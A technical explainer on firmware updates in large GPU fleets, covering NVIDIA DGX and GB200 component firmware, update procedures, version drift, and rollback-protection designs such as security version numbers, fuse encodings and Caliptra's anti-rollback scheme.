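# Firmware Updates, Version Drift and Rollback Protection in Large GPU Fleets

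## The firmware in a GPU server and how it is updated

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that starts and runs the device. A server built for AI work contains dozens of these programs, in its GPUs, network cards, power supplies, drives and the small controllers that supervise the other parts. Makers release new versions to fix faults and close security holes, and operators have to install them, which is continuous work in a fleet of thousands of servers. Servers stop work during an update, and some miss a version or fail partway through installing it. As a result, servers that should be identical end up running different firmware, which is called version drift. Makers have also built in rollback protection, which stops a device from returning to an old version because that version may contain a security hole that the new one closed. This protection can also hinder operators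 who have good reasons to reinstall an old version.

### The parts of one machine

NVIDIA lists all the updatable parts of its DGX H100 and H200, two nearly identical eight-GPU servers. *About Firmware Updates*, from NVIDIA, explains that most of the parts sit on two trays. The motherboard tray holds the main processors and the BMC (baseboard management controller), a small always-on computer that administrators use to manage the server and update most of its firmware. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them and its own management controller, the HMC. The versions below come from NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, released in July 2026.

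| Part | What it does | Version |
|---|---|---|
| **Motherboard tray** | | |
| Host BMC | Manages the server, whether or not the main processors are on | 26.06.24 |
| BIOS | Starts the main processors and loads the operating system | 1.8.0 |
| Two external roots of trust (ERoT) | Check the signatures on BMC and BIOS firmware before it runs | 04.0058 |
| Two programmable logic chips (CPLD) | Control power and reset signals | 0.2.1.9 and 0.2.1.3 |
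| Six power supplies (Delta or LiteOn) | Convert mains power | Delta: 0205, 0201, 0204 |
| Two PCIe switches (Broadcom) | Route data between processors, GPUs and cards | 0.0.7 and 1.0.7 |
| Two PCIe retimers (Astera Labs) | Restore weakened signals | 2.07.19 |
| Ethernet adapters (Intel) | Connect to ordinary networks | 3.60 and 4.50 |
| Drives (Samsung, Micron, Kioxia) | Store the operating system and data | One per model |
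| TPM | Keeps keys and a record of what ran at start-up | 15.21, 15.23, 15.24 or 15.25 |
| **GPU tray** | | |
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | Starts each GPU | 96.00.DA.00.0C (H100), 96.00.DA.00.11 (H200) |
| NVSwitch | Connects the GPUs | 96.10.73.00.01 |
| HMC | Manages the GPU tray | HGX-22.10-1-rc83 |
| ERoTs | Check signatures on this tray | 00.02.0192 |
| Programmable logic (FPGA) | Control functions on this tray | 2.53 |
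| PCIe switch and retimers | As on the motherboard tray | 1.9.5F and 2.7.20 |

A row in this table can stand for many devices. The server has six Delta power supplies, each with three firmware versions, for a total of 18. The eight GPUs, plus the ten drives and ten ConnectX-7 network devices listed in an earlier edition of the guide, NVIDIA (2024), bring the total to 46 version numbers to keep correct, not counting the controllers.

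Identical chips do not always take identical firmware. The same Astera Labs retimer sits on both trays, but its current version is different on each. DMTF's *PLDM for Firmware Update Specification*, an industry standard for delivering firmware inside a server, allows a package to identify its target more precisely than by chip model, because a chip may need one image on a plug-in card and another on a main board. NVIDIA lists four versions side by side for the TPM, so a component can have more than one correct version.

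Some servers also carry DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors and operating system, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. A BlueField also has its own BMC. The BlueField BMC manual, NVIDIA (2026), treats that BMC, a companion chip called the CEC and a spare "golden" image as separate things to maintain.

A rack has many more firmware versions to track than a single server. A GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs into one network, and NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* covers compute trays, NVLink switch trays and power shelves. Its sample listing for one compute tray has 33 version entries. At four GPUs per tray, a rack has 18 compute trays, which together have 594 entries. Each switch tray adds a BMC, a BIOS, root-of-trust chips, five programmable logic devices, the switch chip's firmware and an operating system called NVOS, according to the release notes for the rack's software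 and firmware (NVIDIA, 2026). The power shelves have two more versions.

### From chip maker to operator

NVIDIA writes the firmware for its own GPUs and NVSwitches. It relies on other companies for the power supplies, drives, retimers and Intel network adapters. Usually the maker of each of these parts writes the firmware, and the server maker tests it and includes it in a bundle.

The supply chain behind a BMC's firmware can be longer. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1*, from early 2026, fixes a list of BMC flaws that came to NVIDIA from AMI, which supplies BMC software to server makers. One of them, CVE-2022-22822, is a flaw in Expat, an open-source library for reading XML, and its number dates from 2022. The fix presumably passed from the Expat project to AMI, then to NVIDIA, and then to operators, who still had to install it.

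Operators who buy from another server maker get NVIDIA's firmware through that company. NVIDIA sells the GPU tray as a component, the HGX baseboard, and other companies build servers around it. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes NVIDIA's H100 baseboard firmware repackaged as a Dell update for Dell's own management controller. Cisco (2026) includes GPU firmware in the bundle for its UCS C885A M8 server, and the version in its sample inventory, HGX-22.10-1-rc80, follows the same numbering as the HMC entry in the DGX list. Lenovo has its own procedure for GB300 trays, in which updating the HMC also updates the processors and GPUs. So the same NVIDIA image can reach two operators under different package names, and quite possibly months apart. The image may also become unavailable, as Cisco warns in its guide to a newer GPU server that vendors can replace or withdraw firmware.

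NVIDIA releases new firmware often. Its *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists six releases between April 2025 and July 2026, and NVIDIA's update instructions already refer to a newer BMC version, 26.11.10. A single release can contain packages of different ages. The July 2026 archive contains three packages whose numbers appear to be dates, two from June 2026 and one, for the GPU tray, from October 2025. GPU trays in newer machines have received security fixes more recently, in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* (July 2026) and *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* (August 2026).

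### One update, step by step

Before an update, the operator stops all work on the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* rules out even nvidia-smi, the standard command for checking a GPU's status, because running it can prevent the VBIOS update. A heavy load at the wrong moment can leave a component unusable.

The update itself combines two DMTF standards. Redfish is a web-style interface through which the operator talks to the BMC, and PLDM governs what passes between the BMC and the devices behind it. DMTF's *Redfish Firmware Update White Paper* (2024) divides the work into transfer, verification, installation and activation, with transfer and verification each happening twice, once for the system and once for the device. On a DGX the sequence looks like this:

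1. **Package.** The operator downloads the package and compares its versions with the installed ones. A PLDM package opens with a header that identifies the devices it is for, lists the images inside with their sizes and versions, and includes a checksum.
2. **Transfer.** The operator sends the package to the BMC, which matches it to the devices present. The device then requests its image piece by piece, naming the position and length of each piece, until it has the whole.
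3. **Signature check.** DMTF leaves the method of verification to each device's maker. On the DGX H100/H200, according to NVIDIA's *Security*, a feature named Secure Flash keeps unsigned and unverified images off the system.
4. **Writing to flash.** The device writes the image to its permanent memory. Some devices have no room for a temporary copy, so they write each piece to its final place as it arrives and verify the image afterwards.
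5. **Activation.** A reset or power cycle makes the device start from the new image. Until then the old firmware usually goes on running.
6. **Version check.** The operator lists the installed versions again and compares them with the package.

NVIDIA also prescribes an update order. The operator updates and restarts the BMC first, since it carries out most of the later updates. The other motherboard components follow, then the GPU tray, whose components update in parallel. The operator confirms that the tray's root of trust has finished a background copy to its spare image, power-cycles the server and checks the versions. Similar copies for the BMC and BIOS come next. The operator then removes power completely before updating the network cards, TPM and drives. Some upgrades also require an intermediate release. A server on release 1.0.0 or 1.1.1 must move to 1.1.3 before 24.09.1, and an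 operator who skips 1.1.3 must reset the settings to factory defaults.

Activation is the easiest step to leave unfinished, because different parts need different resets. The BMC needs only its own restart. The BIOS, the PCIe parts and the GPU tray need a cold reset of the whole server. The ERoTs and CPLDs start their new firmware only after a full power cut, which on a DGX means unplugging every power supply for five to six minutes or switching off a remotely controlled power strip. On GB200 trays, an operator can do the equivalent by command. Until the new firmware is activated, the GB200 management software shows the update as "pending", meaning that the new image is in flash but the old one is still running. A BlueField can stay in this state even after a reboot, because a warm reboot of the server has no effect on the card unless an administrator has first set a trigger for it (NVIDIA,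 2025). For the NVLink switch tray, NVIDIA says the operator can either reboot at once or install the firmware now and reboot by hand later.

### Through the BMC or from the host

Engineers call the BMC route "out-of-band" because it bypasses the server's operating system. In the older "in-band" route, an administrator logs in to the operating system and runs each maker's own tool. DGX operators still update ConnectX-7 cards this way. All of these tools need a working operating system and administrator rights.

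DMTF wrote the PLDM standard largely to avoid this. HPE sees a real benefit for customers in that devices that once needed a server reboot no longer do, though most parts in NVIDIA's machines still need some kind of reset to activate new firmware. Drives are partway through the change. On the DGX H100/H200, updating drives through the BMC requires at least BMC version 25.12.11, and from version 26.11.10 three drive models get their firmware from the ordinary motherboard package. One of the three, the Micron 7450, must already run version E2MU300 to be updated this way. The July 2026 list has that drive at E2MU200, so an operator who followed the list exactly must update those drives from the host once more before the motherboard package can update them.

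The two routes also require the machine to be in conflicting states, so a script that works on one server can fail on another. Cisco's server must be off for a BIOS update, so the update script has to run on another computer. Dell's management controller does not list the GPU baseboard while the server is off, so the baseboard update fails. On GB200 trays, NVIDIA says the operating system should be fully up before the VBIOS update.

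### Why an old, genuine image is a danger

Firmware matters to the security of an AI cluster because it runs beneath the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system replaces what is on the drives but not what is in the flash memory of the BMC, BIOS and GPUs. Even NVIDIA's procedure for permanently destroying data on a DGX covers only the solid-state drives. Whoever controls the BMC can also gain access to the rest of the server. Cisco shows administrators how to use it to view the server's console, attach a disk image over the network and install a new operating system. An intruder with the same access could do the same, and could then reach training data and model weights on that server. NVIDIA recommends a separate, firewalled network for the BMC port and has added BIOS settings that restrict the host's access to the BMC.

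Signatures protect this layer only in part. *Using Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS) to Protect Firmware Packages* (Housley, 2005) uses a digital signature to detect any modification of a package and to establish where it came from. An image that the maker signed three years ago still passes both checks, even if it has a vulnerability that is now widely known. An attacker who has obtained a BMC password or administrator rights can therefore install the old image, reset the device and exploit a vulnerability that the maker fixed in a later release.

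Update software usually compares versions, and by default it will often skip an older image. This protects against mistakes more than against attackers. In PLDM, the number used to compare versions is optional. Redfish has a ForceUpdate option that makes the BMC bypass its update policies, including any against downgrades. A Redfish inventory can show a "lowest supported version", but DMTF describes it as a recommendation to whoever runs the update. Some devices don't compare versions at all. AMD's *PLDM IFWI Update*, which covers its Alveo accelerator cards, states that there is no version check and that every PLDM update counts as forced. To stop an attacker, the device itself needs a rule that no request can switch off. DMTF allows for such a rule, giving a minimum version as an example, and makers enforce these rules with fuses or protected counters.

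### Why operators go back

"Rollback" also refers to an ordinary repair, which is reinstalling an earlier firmware version when a new one introduces faults. This is often the quickest fix. The GB200 notes for release 1.3.2 list a fix for a regression (a fault introduced by an earlier change) that made compute nodes hang intermittently under certain heavy workloads. Before that fix came out, operators whose nodes were hanging had reason to return to the previous version.

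Vendors sometimes tell operators to downgrade firmware. NVIDIA's *Downgrading Firmware for Mellanox ConnectX-4 Cards* describes an automatic updater in DGX OS 5.0.0 that installed network-card firmware 12.28.2040 instead of the recommended 12.28.2006. NVIDIA corrected the updater, but the corrected version did not downgrade affected cards because their firmware was already newer, so operators had to force the downgrade manually.

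NVIDIA also documents a general downgrade procedure for the DGX H100, in which the operator turns on ForceUpdate, installs the older package, and turns ForceUpdate off again. For the GB200 rack, it publishes a tested path for upgrades and downgrades. In release 1.3.6, that path covers only moves between 1.3.6 and 1.3.2.

An attacker can restore a flaw by reinstalling old firmware, just as an operator can reinstall it to make a repair. In both cases, someone with valid credentials supplies a genuine old image, so the device cannot distinguish a repair from an attack. The maker can, however, decide in advance which old versions are too dangerous for anyone to reinstall. It does this with a security version number (SVN), which is stored in the signed firmware and is separate from the ordinary version number. The maker raises the SVN only when a release must make earlier ones unacceptable.

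## How rollback protection works, according to published designs

A device with rollback protection stores a security floor, which is the lowest security version number (SVN) it will accept. Before it runs a firmware image, it compares the image's SVN with the floor. If the SVN is below the floor, the device rejects the image, even if the maker's signature on it is valid.

The signature has to cover the SVN, because otherwise an attacker could write a higher number into an old image. This was difficult in TF-M, open-source security firmware for small Arm processors, because the signature covered a header that was nearly full, but not the data at the end of the file. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* proposes extending the signature to part of that data so that the SVN can go there.

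An SVN separate from the firmware version lets operators return to some older versions. Suppose a maker ships versions 2.1 and 2.2 with SVN 3, then fixes a serious vulnerability in version 2.3 and gives it SVN 4. While the floor is 3, an operator can install any of the three. Once the floor is 4, only version 2.3 and later versions will start.

The device must also make the comparison every time it starts. Someone who can write directly to the flash chip, or who controls a server that supplies firmware over the network, can put an old image in place without going through the update procedure. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the Open Compute Project (OCP), advises against relying solely on update-time checks in firmware, since an attacker who exploits a flaw in that firmware could make a lasting change. The start-up check belongs in ROM, code that is fixed when the chip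 is made.

### What the standards require

The US standards agency NIST has moved from recommending rollback protection to requiring it. In *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (SP 800-147B), Regenscheid (2014) wrote that a server "should" be able to prevent an unauthorized return to an earlier genuine BIOS. In these documents, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. Regenscheid also let administrators authorize a rollback or turn the protection off, depending on their security and availability needs. The guideline covers the BIOS and anything stored with it, but not the firmware on add-in cards, so it excludes most of the firmware in a GPU server.

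NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), drafted in 2017 and released in final form in May 2018, cover parts that earlier guidelines had missed. The draft names network controllers and graphics processors among them. Under the draft, a device's update mechanism "shall be capable of preventing" unauthorized updates to an earlier version with a security weakness. The draft only recommends such protection for recovery from corrupted firmware, but it warns that restoring the version an attacker has just exploited may lead to a cycle of attack and recovery.

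Because the requirement says "capable of", a product can comply even if its maker never uses the mechanism. The word "unauthorized" allows an administrator to approve a downgrade, so an attacker with a stolen administrator password could approve one too. NIST suggests requiring a person at the machine for a rollback, and does not count a remote console as physical presence. That might suit an office with a few servers, but in a fleet of thousands it would mean sending technicians to every rack.

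The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-center operators and hardware makers share designs, has a stricter rule. Every device must have a mechanism that prevents older firmware from running, even if it is validly signed, with no exception for administrators (Kelly).

### Places to keep the floor

The most durable place to store the minimum allowed firmware version is a row of fuses, which are bits in a chip that can change from 0 to 1 once and never change back. Reinstalling firmware or erasing the flash doesn't affect them. However, the number of fuses is fixed when the chip leaves the factory, each separately updated piece of firmware may need its own row, and a fuse set by mistake can't be reset.

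A counter in protected storage is the usual alternative. Ban takes four requirements for one from Arm's security architecture:

- Only trusted software can raise it.
- Nothing can lower it.
- It stops at its maximum and does not wrap round to zero.
- It keeps its value without power for the life of the device.

A counter like this can reach high numbers without using a fuse for each step. But if it is stored in rewritable memory, the circuits or code protecting that memory must keep the counter from going down, and a flaw in them could let an attacker reset it.

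Some devices don't need a stored floor. According to Ban, a boot loader may compare a new image's SVN with that of the installed image, provided the installed image is in on-chip memory and the loader trusts the running software. This requires nothing extra, but the method doesn't work if the image is in an external flash chip, because anyone who replaces the image also replaces the floor. Ban recommends using a real counter wherever the hardware has one.

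Another approach is to list forbidden versions. UEFI, the standard behind most modern server BIOSes, has such a list for secure boot, called dbx. It contains hashes (digital fingerprints) of forbidden boot programs, or the certificates used to sign them. A list can be more precise than a minimum version. If version 8 introduced a flaw that version 7 never had, a list can forbid version 8 alone, while a minimum version of 9 blocks both. Whoever controls the list can also correct a wrong entry.

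But a list of forbidden programs blocks only the programs on it, so the list grows as each vulnerable build adds its own hash, and the firmware storage that holds it is small and rewritable. The maker can instead forbid a whole certificate, but that also blocks every good program signed with it. The list must also be distributed separately, so a machine that missed the latest version will still run the newly forbidden programs. Arm recommends that machines also carry a default copy of the list. A machine reset to its defaults would block only the programs on that copy.

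Developers of Linux boot software created SBAT to keep the revocation list short. Each signed program lists its components with a generation number for each, and the machine stores the lowest generation it will accept for each component name. One entry can then block every older build of a component. These minimums are security floors kept in rewritable storage. SBAT protects boot loaders, not the firmware inside a GPU or power supply, though NVIDIA uses its own version lists on network cards, as the next section explains.

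### Caliptra's floors

Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design for chip makers to build into data-center processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. It began at the Open Compute Project and is now maintained by the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group. Caliptra uses fuses to store the minimum firmware versions it will accept.

The fuller version of the design has two small processors. The Caliptra core checks signatures and enforces the main floors. The MCU (manufacturer control unit) loads the rest of the chip's firmware, and all fuse writes go through it. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* explains how they divide the work, and calls an image's SVN `current_svn` and the floor `min_svn`. A release can have a `current_svn` of 10 and a `min_svn` of 7, so a device running it can still go back to 7, 8 or 9. This lets a maker ship a fix early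 and block the old versions later.

The specification presents the two numbers as independent, but its own rules make them so for only part of the firmware:

| Firmware | What sets the new floor | When the floor rises |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | The SVN of the image | Automatically, after Caliptra authenticates an image with a higher SVN |
| SoC manifest (a signed list of the chip's firmware) and the MCU's main firmware | The SVN of the SoC manifest | Automatically, after Caliptra authenticates a manifest with a higher SVN |
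| Component manifest (a signed list of component SVNs and floors) | A minimum in its header | When that minimum is above the floor in the fuses |
| Individual components | A minimum in each component's entry | When that minimum is above the floor in the fuses |

After a single boot with a higher SVN, a device can't return to a version of Caliptra's own firmware or the SoC manifest with a lower SVN. Operators therefore need to decide whether to accept a release before installing it. Large operators may have more control, because Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the device's maker and its owner. An operator that holds the owner key can keep a release off its machines by not signing it.

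An update goes through these steps, and the floor rises when the ROM burns the fuses:

1. **Package check.** During a PLDM update, the MCU's running firmware compares the SVNs in the package with the fuses. If one is too low, it rejects the package before anything can activate it. Where it can read the SVN inside a component, it also checks that the manifest gives the same number.
2. **Reset.** After activation, Caliptra authenticates the firmware again and compares its SVN with the floor.
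3. **Fuse burning.** The MCU's ROM burns the fuses for any higher floor. It does this before handing control to firmware that an update can change.
4. **Component check.** The MCU's main firmware starts and compares each protected component with its floor before loading it.

An update that is still pending has therefore not raised any version floor, so the operator can replace it and still return to the earlier firmware. Committing an update does not always require a full power cycle. Caliptra supports "hitless" updates, which take effect without restarting the server, and a short reset of the MCU alone is enough for its ROM to burn fuses.

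Component floors are optional. The chip maker decides how many sets of fuses to provide, and several components can share one set if they always update together. A component with no fuses of its own still starts, with a warning in the log, but only the SoC manifest's floor protects it. If the MCU's firmware contains no component manifest, the component floors have no effect. A maker that adds component floors later would therefore also have to raise the SoC manifest's floor to block earlier releases. The component manifest has its own floor to stop someone from bringing back an older manifest with weaker rules.

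An operator may be unable to return to an older component even when that component's floor allows it. Caliptra also checks each component's hash against the SoC manifest, so the older component needs a manifest that lists its hash. If the manifest's own floor has risen above the old manifest's version, Caliptra rejects the old manifest, and the maker has to sign a new one that includes the older component.

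### Raising a floor from 7 to 9

Fuses cannot store a changing number in ordinary binary because a burned fuse cannot be reset. Going from 7 (0111) to 9 (1001) would require turning two bits off. Burning only the new bit would give 15 (1111), and a device running SVN 10 would then reject its own firmware.

CHIPS Alliance therefore requires an encoding in which each increase in the version floor burns one more fuse position, so a floor of 7 is stored as seven burned positions. It calls this one-hot encoding. Other makers call it a thermometer code because the row of burned fuses grows like the liquid in a thermometer.

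The recommended layout uses three fuses for each position and treats the position as set if any one of them reads 1. This is safer than a majority vote because a fuse is far more likely to be stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself, and two bad fuses out of three could make a majority vote miss a step that the chip had burned. Error-correcting codes don't work here because their check bits would have to change each time the floor rose.

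Suppose a component is running SVN 10 and its minimum SVN is 7. Ten positions, at three fuses each, take up 30 of the 32 fuses in the specification's component slot. The device accepts existing releases with SVNs from 7 to 10. The maker then signs MCU firmware whose component manifest raises the minimum to 9. At the next reset, the ROM must burn six fuses, but the power fails after it burns the first.

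| Moment | Positions 1–7 | Position 8 | Position 9 | Position 10 | Floor | Releases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | All burned | 000 | 000 | 000 | 7 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Power fails | All burned | 100 | 000 | 000 | 8 | 8, 9, 10 |
| After the next start | All burned | 111 | 111 | 000 | 9 | 9, 10 |

The interruption leaves the floor at 8, because one burned fuse is enough to set a position. At the next start, the ROM reads 8 from the fuses and 9 from the manifest, and raises the floor to 9. The floor cannot fall below 7, because the 21 fuses that set it are already burned and cannot be restored. The device keeps working throughout, since its own firmware has SVN 10.

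If the power fails after the ROM burns the first fuse for position 9 but before it burns the two spares, the stored floor is already 9. The ROM burns fuses only when the requested floor is higher than the stored one, so under that rule it would not burn the spares at the next start. The floor would be correct but would depend on a single fuse. CHIPS Alliance says that the next start completes any interrupted burn, but a chip maker would need an extra check to make that true in this case.

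### Mistakes and limits

Suppose the manifest should have raised a component's minimum SVN to 9 but raised it to 10. The device still starts, because a component's minimum cannot be higher than the SVN given for that component in the same manifest. But the operator can no longer go back to firmware with SVN 9. If release 10 hangs under heavy load, as one GB200 release did, the only remedy in the specification is a new release with an SVN of at least 10.

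MITRE's *MID-030*, an entry in the EMB3D catalog of threats to embedded devices and defenses against them, notes that a vendor can repackage earlier firmware under a new version number. The operator cannot do this without the vendor's signing key, so its nodes stay on the faulty release until the vendor issues a new one.

If the floor rises automatically, a maker could raise it too far by signing a release with the wrong SVN. For example, if the release after SVN 10 were signed as 20 instead of 11, every device that started it would get a floor of 20, and nine SVNs would be wasted. Caliptra has another fuse field that sets the highest SoC manifest SVN a device may accept, which could presumably limit such a jump.

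Raising the floor can also make a spare image unusable. If the spare has SVN 7 and the floor is 9, the device will reject the spare when it needs it. Kelly recommends activating the new version before revoking the old one, and updating the spare and recovery images as part of the change. OCP also allows recovery firmware to have its own floor.

The number of available steps varies a lot. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 in each of Caliptra's internal counters and expects makers to use them sparingly. The fuse field for Caliptra's own firmware is 128 bits wide, according to CHIPS Alliance. Using three fuses per step would allow only 42 steps, so reaching 64 requires fewer fuses per step or redundancy built into the fuse hardware. The sample settings for component floors have only eight steps. NVIDIA has recently published DGX H100 releases about every three months. At that pace,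 a maker that raised the SVN with each release would use up 64 steps in 16 years and eight steps in two.

When the steps run out, the device keeps enforcing its highest floor, but the maker can no longer raise the floor to block newer releases that turn out to be flawed. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, since the SVN can rise without the floor rising. That argument is weak for components, because the specification also requires a component's SVN to fit within its fuses, so a component with eight steps can never have SVN 9, however low its floor.

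Selling a device does not reset its floors, so a buyer of used hardware inherits them. The device may also have no rollback protection at all, because burning one fuse permanently turns off Caliptra's rollback checks. Caliptra and the MCU then accept any SVN and stop raising floors. CHIPS Alliance's anti-rollback specification reserves the fuse for development and manufacturing and says that nobody should ever burn it on a production device, but its main specification also offers it to platform makers who prefer to handle rollback elsewhere, for example in a separate root-of-trust chip. The device's attestation, its signed report of what it is running, includes the state of the fuse.

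### Automatic increases and increases on command

Makers have to choose between quickly blocking an old version with a known vulnerability and keeping it available in case the new version fails. MITRE compares two ways to raise the minimum version a device will accept. With an automatic increase, the minimum rises as soon as the new firmware has passed its checks and loaded. This prevents an attacker from reinstalling the old version, but also stops the operator from going back to it if the new one turns out to be faulty. With an increase on command, the minimum rises only after a management service confirms that the new version works. The vulnerable version remains installable until then, and an attacker who blocks the confirmation could also prevent the device from ever accepting the new firmware and starting work.

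According to Ban, a boot loader that can restore the previous image should raise the counter only after the new software has run and passed a health check, which may take a second restart. This catches a device that fails immediately, but it would not catch a fault that appears after a week of training.

Caliptra's component floors work much like an increase on command, except that the command is inside a signed image, so an attacker has no separate message to block. But the maker has to sign another release just to raise the floor, and the operator has to install it. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback* describes a chip that lets the user decide whether to raise the floor by writing a new minimum version into one-time memory. If the user never does so, old versions remain usable. How long a fleet should wait before raising a floor depends on its rollout plan, which a later section covers.

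### Two other fuse designs

Microchip also documents a counter with 255 fuses, which the chip converts into an 8-bit number. A number that never changed would need only eight fuses, so being able to raise it one step at a time takes 247 more. Using three fuses per step, as CHIPS Alliance recommends, would take 765 in total. Microchip's counter sets a minimum for the firmware's major revision number, so there is no separate SVN. The chip's firmware can burn the fuses, whereas in Caliptra only ROM code can. Microchip warns that burning a wrong pattern will produce a wrong number.

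NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes the protection in DRIVE, its computing platform for cars. The design shows how a chip maker and its customer can share control of a floor, though it is not evidence of how NVIDIA's data-center GPUs work. For NVIDIA's own firmware, the floor is the sum of two numbers. NVIDIA burns one at the factory, and software cannot change it. The customer can raise the other after the device is in use. If NVIDIA's number is 3 and the customer's is 2, the floor is 5.

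The two numbers use different encodings. For the main boot firmware, NVIDIA's number uses seven fuses in ordinary binary, which allows values up to 127. Binary works here because NVIDIA burns these fuses only once. The customer's number uses 32 fuses in a thermometer code. If NVIDIA finds a serious flaw, it can give later chips a higher number at the factory. Old firmware will then run on older chips but not on new ones. If a server part worked this way, a replacement could reject the firmware version used by the rest of the fleet.

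A customer has to burn another fuse to allow the floor to rise after delivery, though only software enforces that choice. The boot loader then checks the supply voltages and the chip's temperature before burning anything. If they are unsuitable, it starts the machine normally and tries again at the next boot. DRIVE can start from either of two firmware copies, and it raises the floor only to the lower of their SVNs so that the spare keeps working. If one copy is at 6 and the other at 5, the floor goes to 5, and firmware with the flaw that SVN 6 was meant to shut out can still be installed until both copies are at 6.

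Some DRIVE firmware also compares its own SVN with the fuses after starting. This self-check is useful as a second layer but weak on its own, because it works only if the old image already includes the check. For most NVIDIA-owned firmware on the platform, the program that loads an image makes the comparison first. For NVIDIA's Falcon controller firmware, the documentation describes only the self-check and lists the loader's check as to be determined.

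### Attackers who raise the floor

A floor is secure because nobody can lower it, but an attacker could exploit this. MITRE warns that someone who can falsely increase the stored version may leave a device inoperable. If the floor is higher than the SVN of every existing release, the device will reject all of them. An attacker with access to a whole fleet could disable thousands of devices this way. MITRE therefore advises designers to consider whether rollback protection suits their product.

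Published designs limit who can raise the floor. In Caliptra, only the MCU's ROM burns fuses, and it takes new floors only from authenticated images and manifests, so an attacker who controls the running firmware still cannot choose a floor. DRIVE's boot loader can lock fuse burning before the operating system starts, but only if the customer has burned the fuse that turns on the security mode. NVIDIA says the lock is meant to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting". Microchip's counter depends more on the firmware that can program it, unless the chip has other locks.

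Kelly describes a way to limit how far the floor can move at once. In an example based on numbered lists of signing keys, the device advances its counter only if the new list's number is exactly one higher than the current one. A single bad image could then waste only one step of the counter rather than all of it.

None of this stops someone with the maker's signing key, who can produce valid images with any SVN. OCP requires a device to keep trying its other images and connections after a failed start, but if the floor is above every release, the device stays locked out until the maker signs a new one.

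### From specification to product

A GPU or network card that uses Caliptra can still differ from the published design in ways that affect which of its firmware an attacker could roll back. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the ROM that burns the fuses is specific to each chip maker, although the project supplies a framework for writing it. The chip maker also chooses how many component floors there are and how many steps each one has.

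An outside review covers only the version it examined. NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023. CHIPS Alliance published version 1.0 of the specification in March 2024 and added the subsystem containing the MCU in version 2.0, in July 2025. The review therefore predates the published design for the part that now burns the fuses by almost two years. NIST's guidelines do not fill this gap either. In an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193*, a NIST employee who had worked on the original BIOS guideline, SP 800-147, said there was no formal certification process to test whether products met it.

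A chip that follows every rule still gives no rollback protection if its maker never raises the SVN, because every release signed with the same number remains installable. The published designs differ on when to raise it. Ban says the number must go up whenever a release fixes a security flaw, while CHIPS Alliance expects makers to raise it sparingly. Operators of Caliptra devices can see what their maker has done, because the attestation certificate includes both the firmware's SVN and the minimum SVN stored in the fuses.

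## What makers document about downgrading GPUs, network cards, DPUs and switches

An operator who wants to reinstall an older version usually has only the maker's manuals and release notes to rely on, not an open design like Caliptra's. Those documents describe downgrades in three ways. Some devices block downgrades, so the normal update commands can't install the older image. In other cases, the maker calls the downgrade unsupported, which means the maker won't help if something goes wrong, but the device might still accept the image. In the remaining cases, the maker allows the downgrade and provides the commands. An unsupported downgrade is still a security risk unless the device refuses it, because an attacker doesn't need the maker's support.

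### NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, support Secure AI, a set of modes meant to keep a customer's data and models hidden from whoever runs the server. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to downgrade to 1.7.1 or earlier.

NVIDIA also warns about version 1.6.0 in Protected PCIe, a Secure AI mode for jobs that use several GPUs. With that version, a GPU might "fall off the bus" during boot, meaning that the server loses contact with it, so NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 instead. But an operator who later moves to 1.8.0 has no supported way back, even after finding a new fault there. The GPU tray package in NVIDIA's July 2026 release for the DGX H100 and H200 is already at 1.9.0. If that number belongs to the same series, which seems likely, Secure AI customers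 who follow the current guide already have no supported way back to 1.7.0.

NVIDIA gives no reason for the limit. A security floor stored in fuses would normally apply whether or not Secure AI was on, so the limit may come from something specific to Secure AI, such as its attestation checks. But the page covers only Secure AI, and the limit may apply to other systems too.

NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* gives the general ForceUpdate procedure for the DGX H100 and H200. It includes a step for the operator to confirm that the package contains the wanted version, but lists no version below which the procedure fails. The guide for the newer DGX B200 (NVIDIA, 2025) also has a chapter on forcing a downgrade.

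NVIDIA's *Known Issues* says that one part of the B200, the retimers (chips that restore weakened signals), can't be returned to an earlier bundle once an operator has installed bundle 26.07.1. NVIDIA calls this "a design limitation". The retimers' firmware version is the same in each bundle, so an ordinary version comparison can't explain the failure. The newer copy might have a higher SVN, or the package format might have changed.

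The harm is probably small because the retimers are already running the version that the older bundle would install, but a script that treats one failed component as a failed update would report an error on every node.

None of these documents gives an SVN, a security floor or a fuse count for any NVIDIA GPU.

### NVIDIA's network cards

NVIDIA explains much more about its ConnectX network cards. On older cards, the update tool checks a new image and writes it directly to flash memory. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes a different method, available from the ConnectX-4 onwards, in which the firmware already running on the card does the checking and closes off direct access to the flash. It accepts a new image only if the image passes four checks:

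- It has a valid signature from a key that the running firmware recognizes.
- It is for the same device model.
- It also enforces secure updates.
- Its version is not on a list of forbidden versions.

The list is a section of the firmware image, and whoever builds the image must add it before signing so that the signature covers it. NVIDIA's example, dated June 2018, has 32 slots, one of them filled, and a separate field for the minimum allowed version, set to zero. A card with those settings would presumably refuse one version and accept all others, older or newer.

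The field name `min_allowed_fw_version` suggests that it refers to the ordinary version number, not an SVN. Customers who sign firmware with their own keys can also write their own list, so a large operator could forbid a version that NVIDIA still permits.

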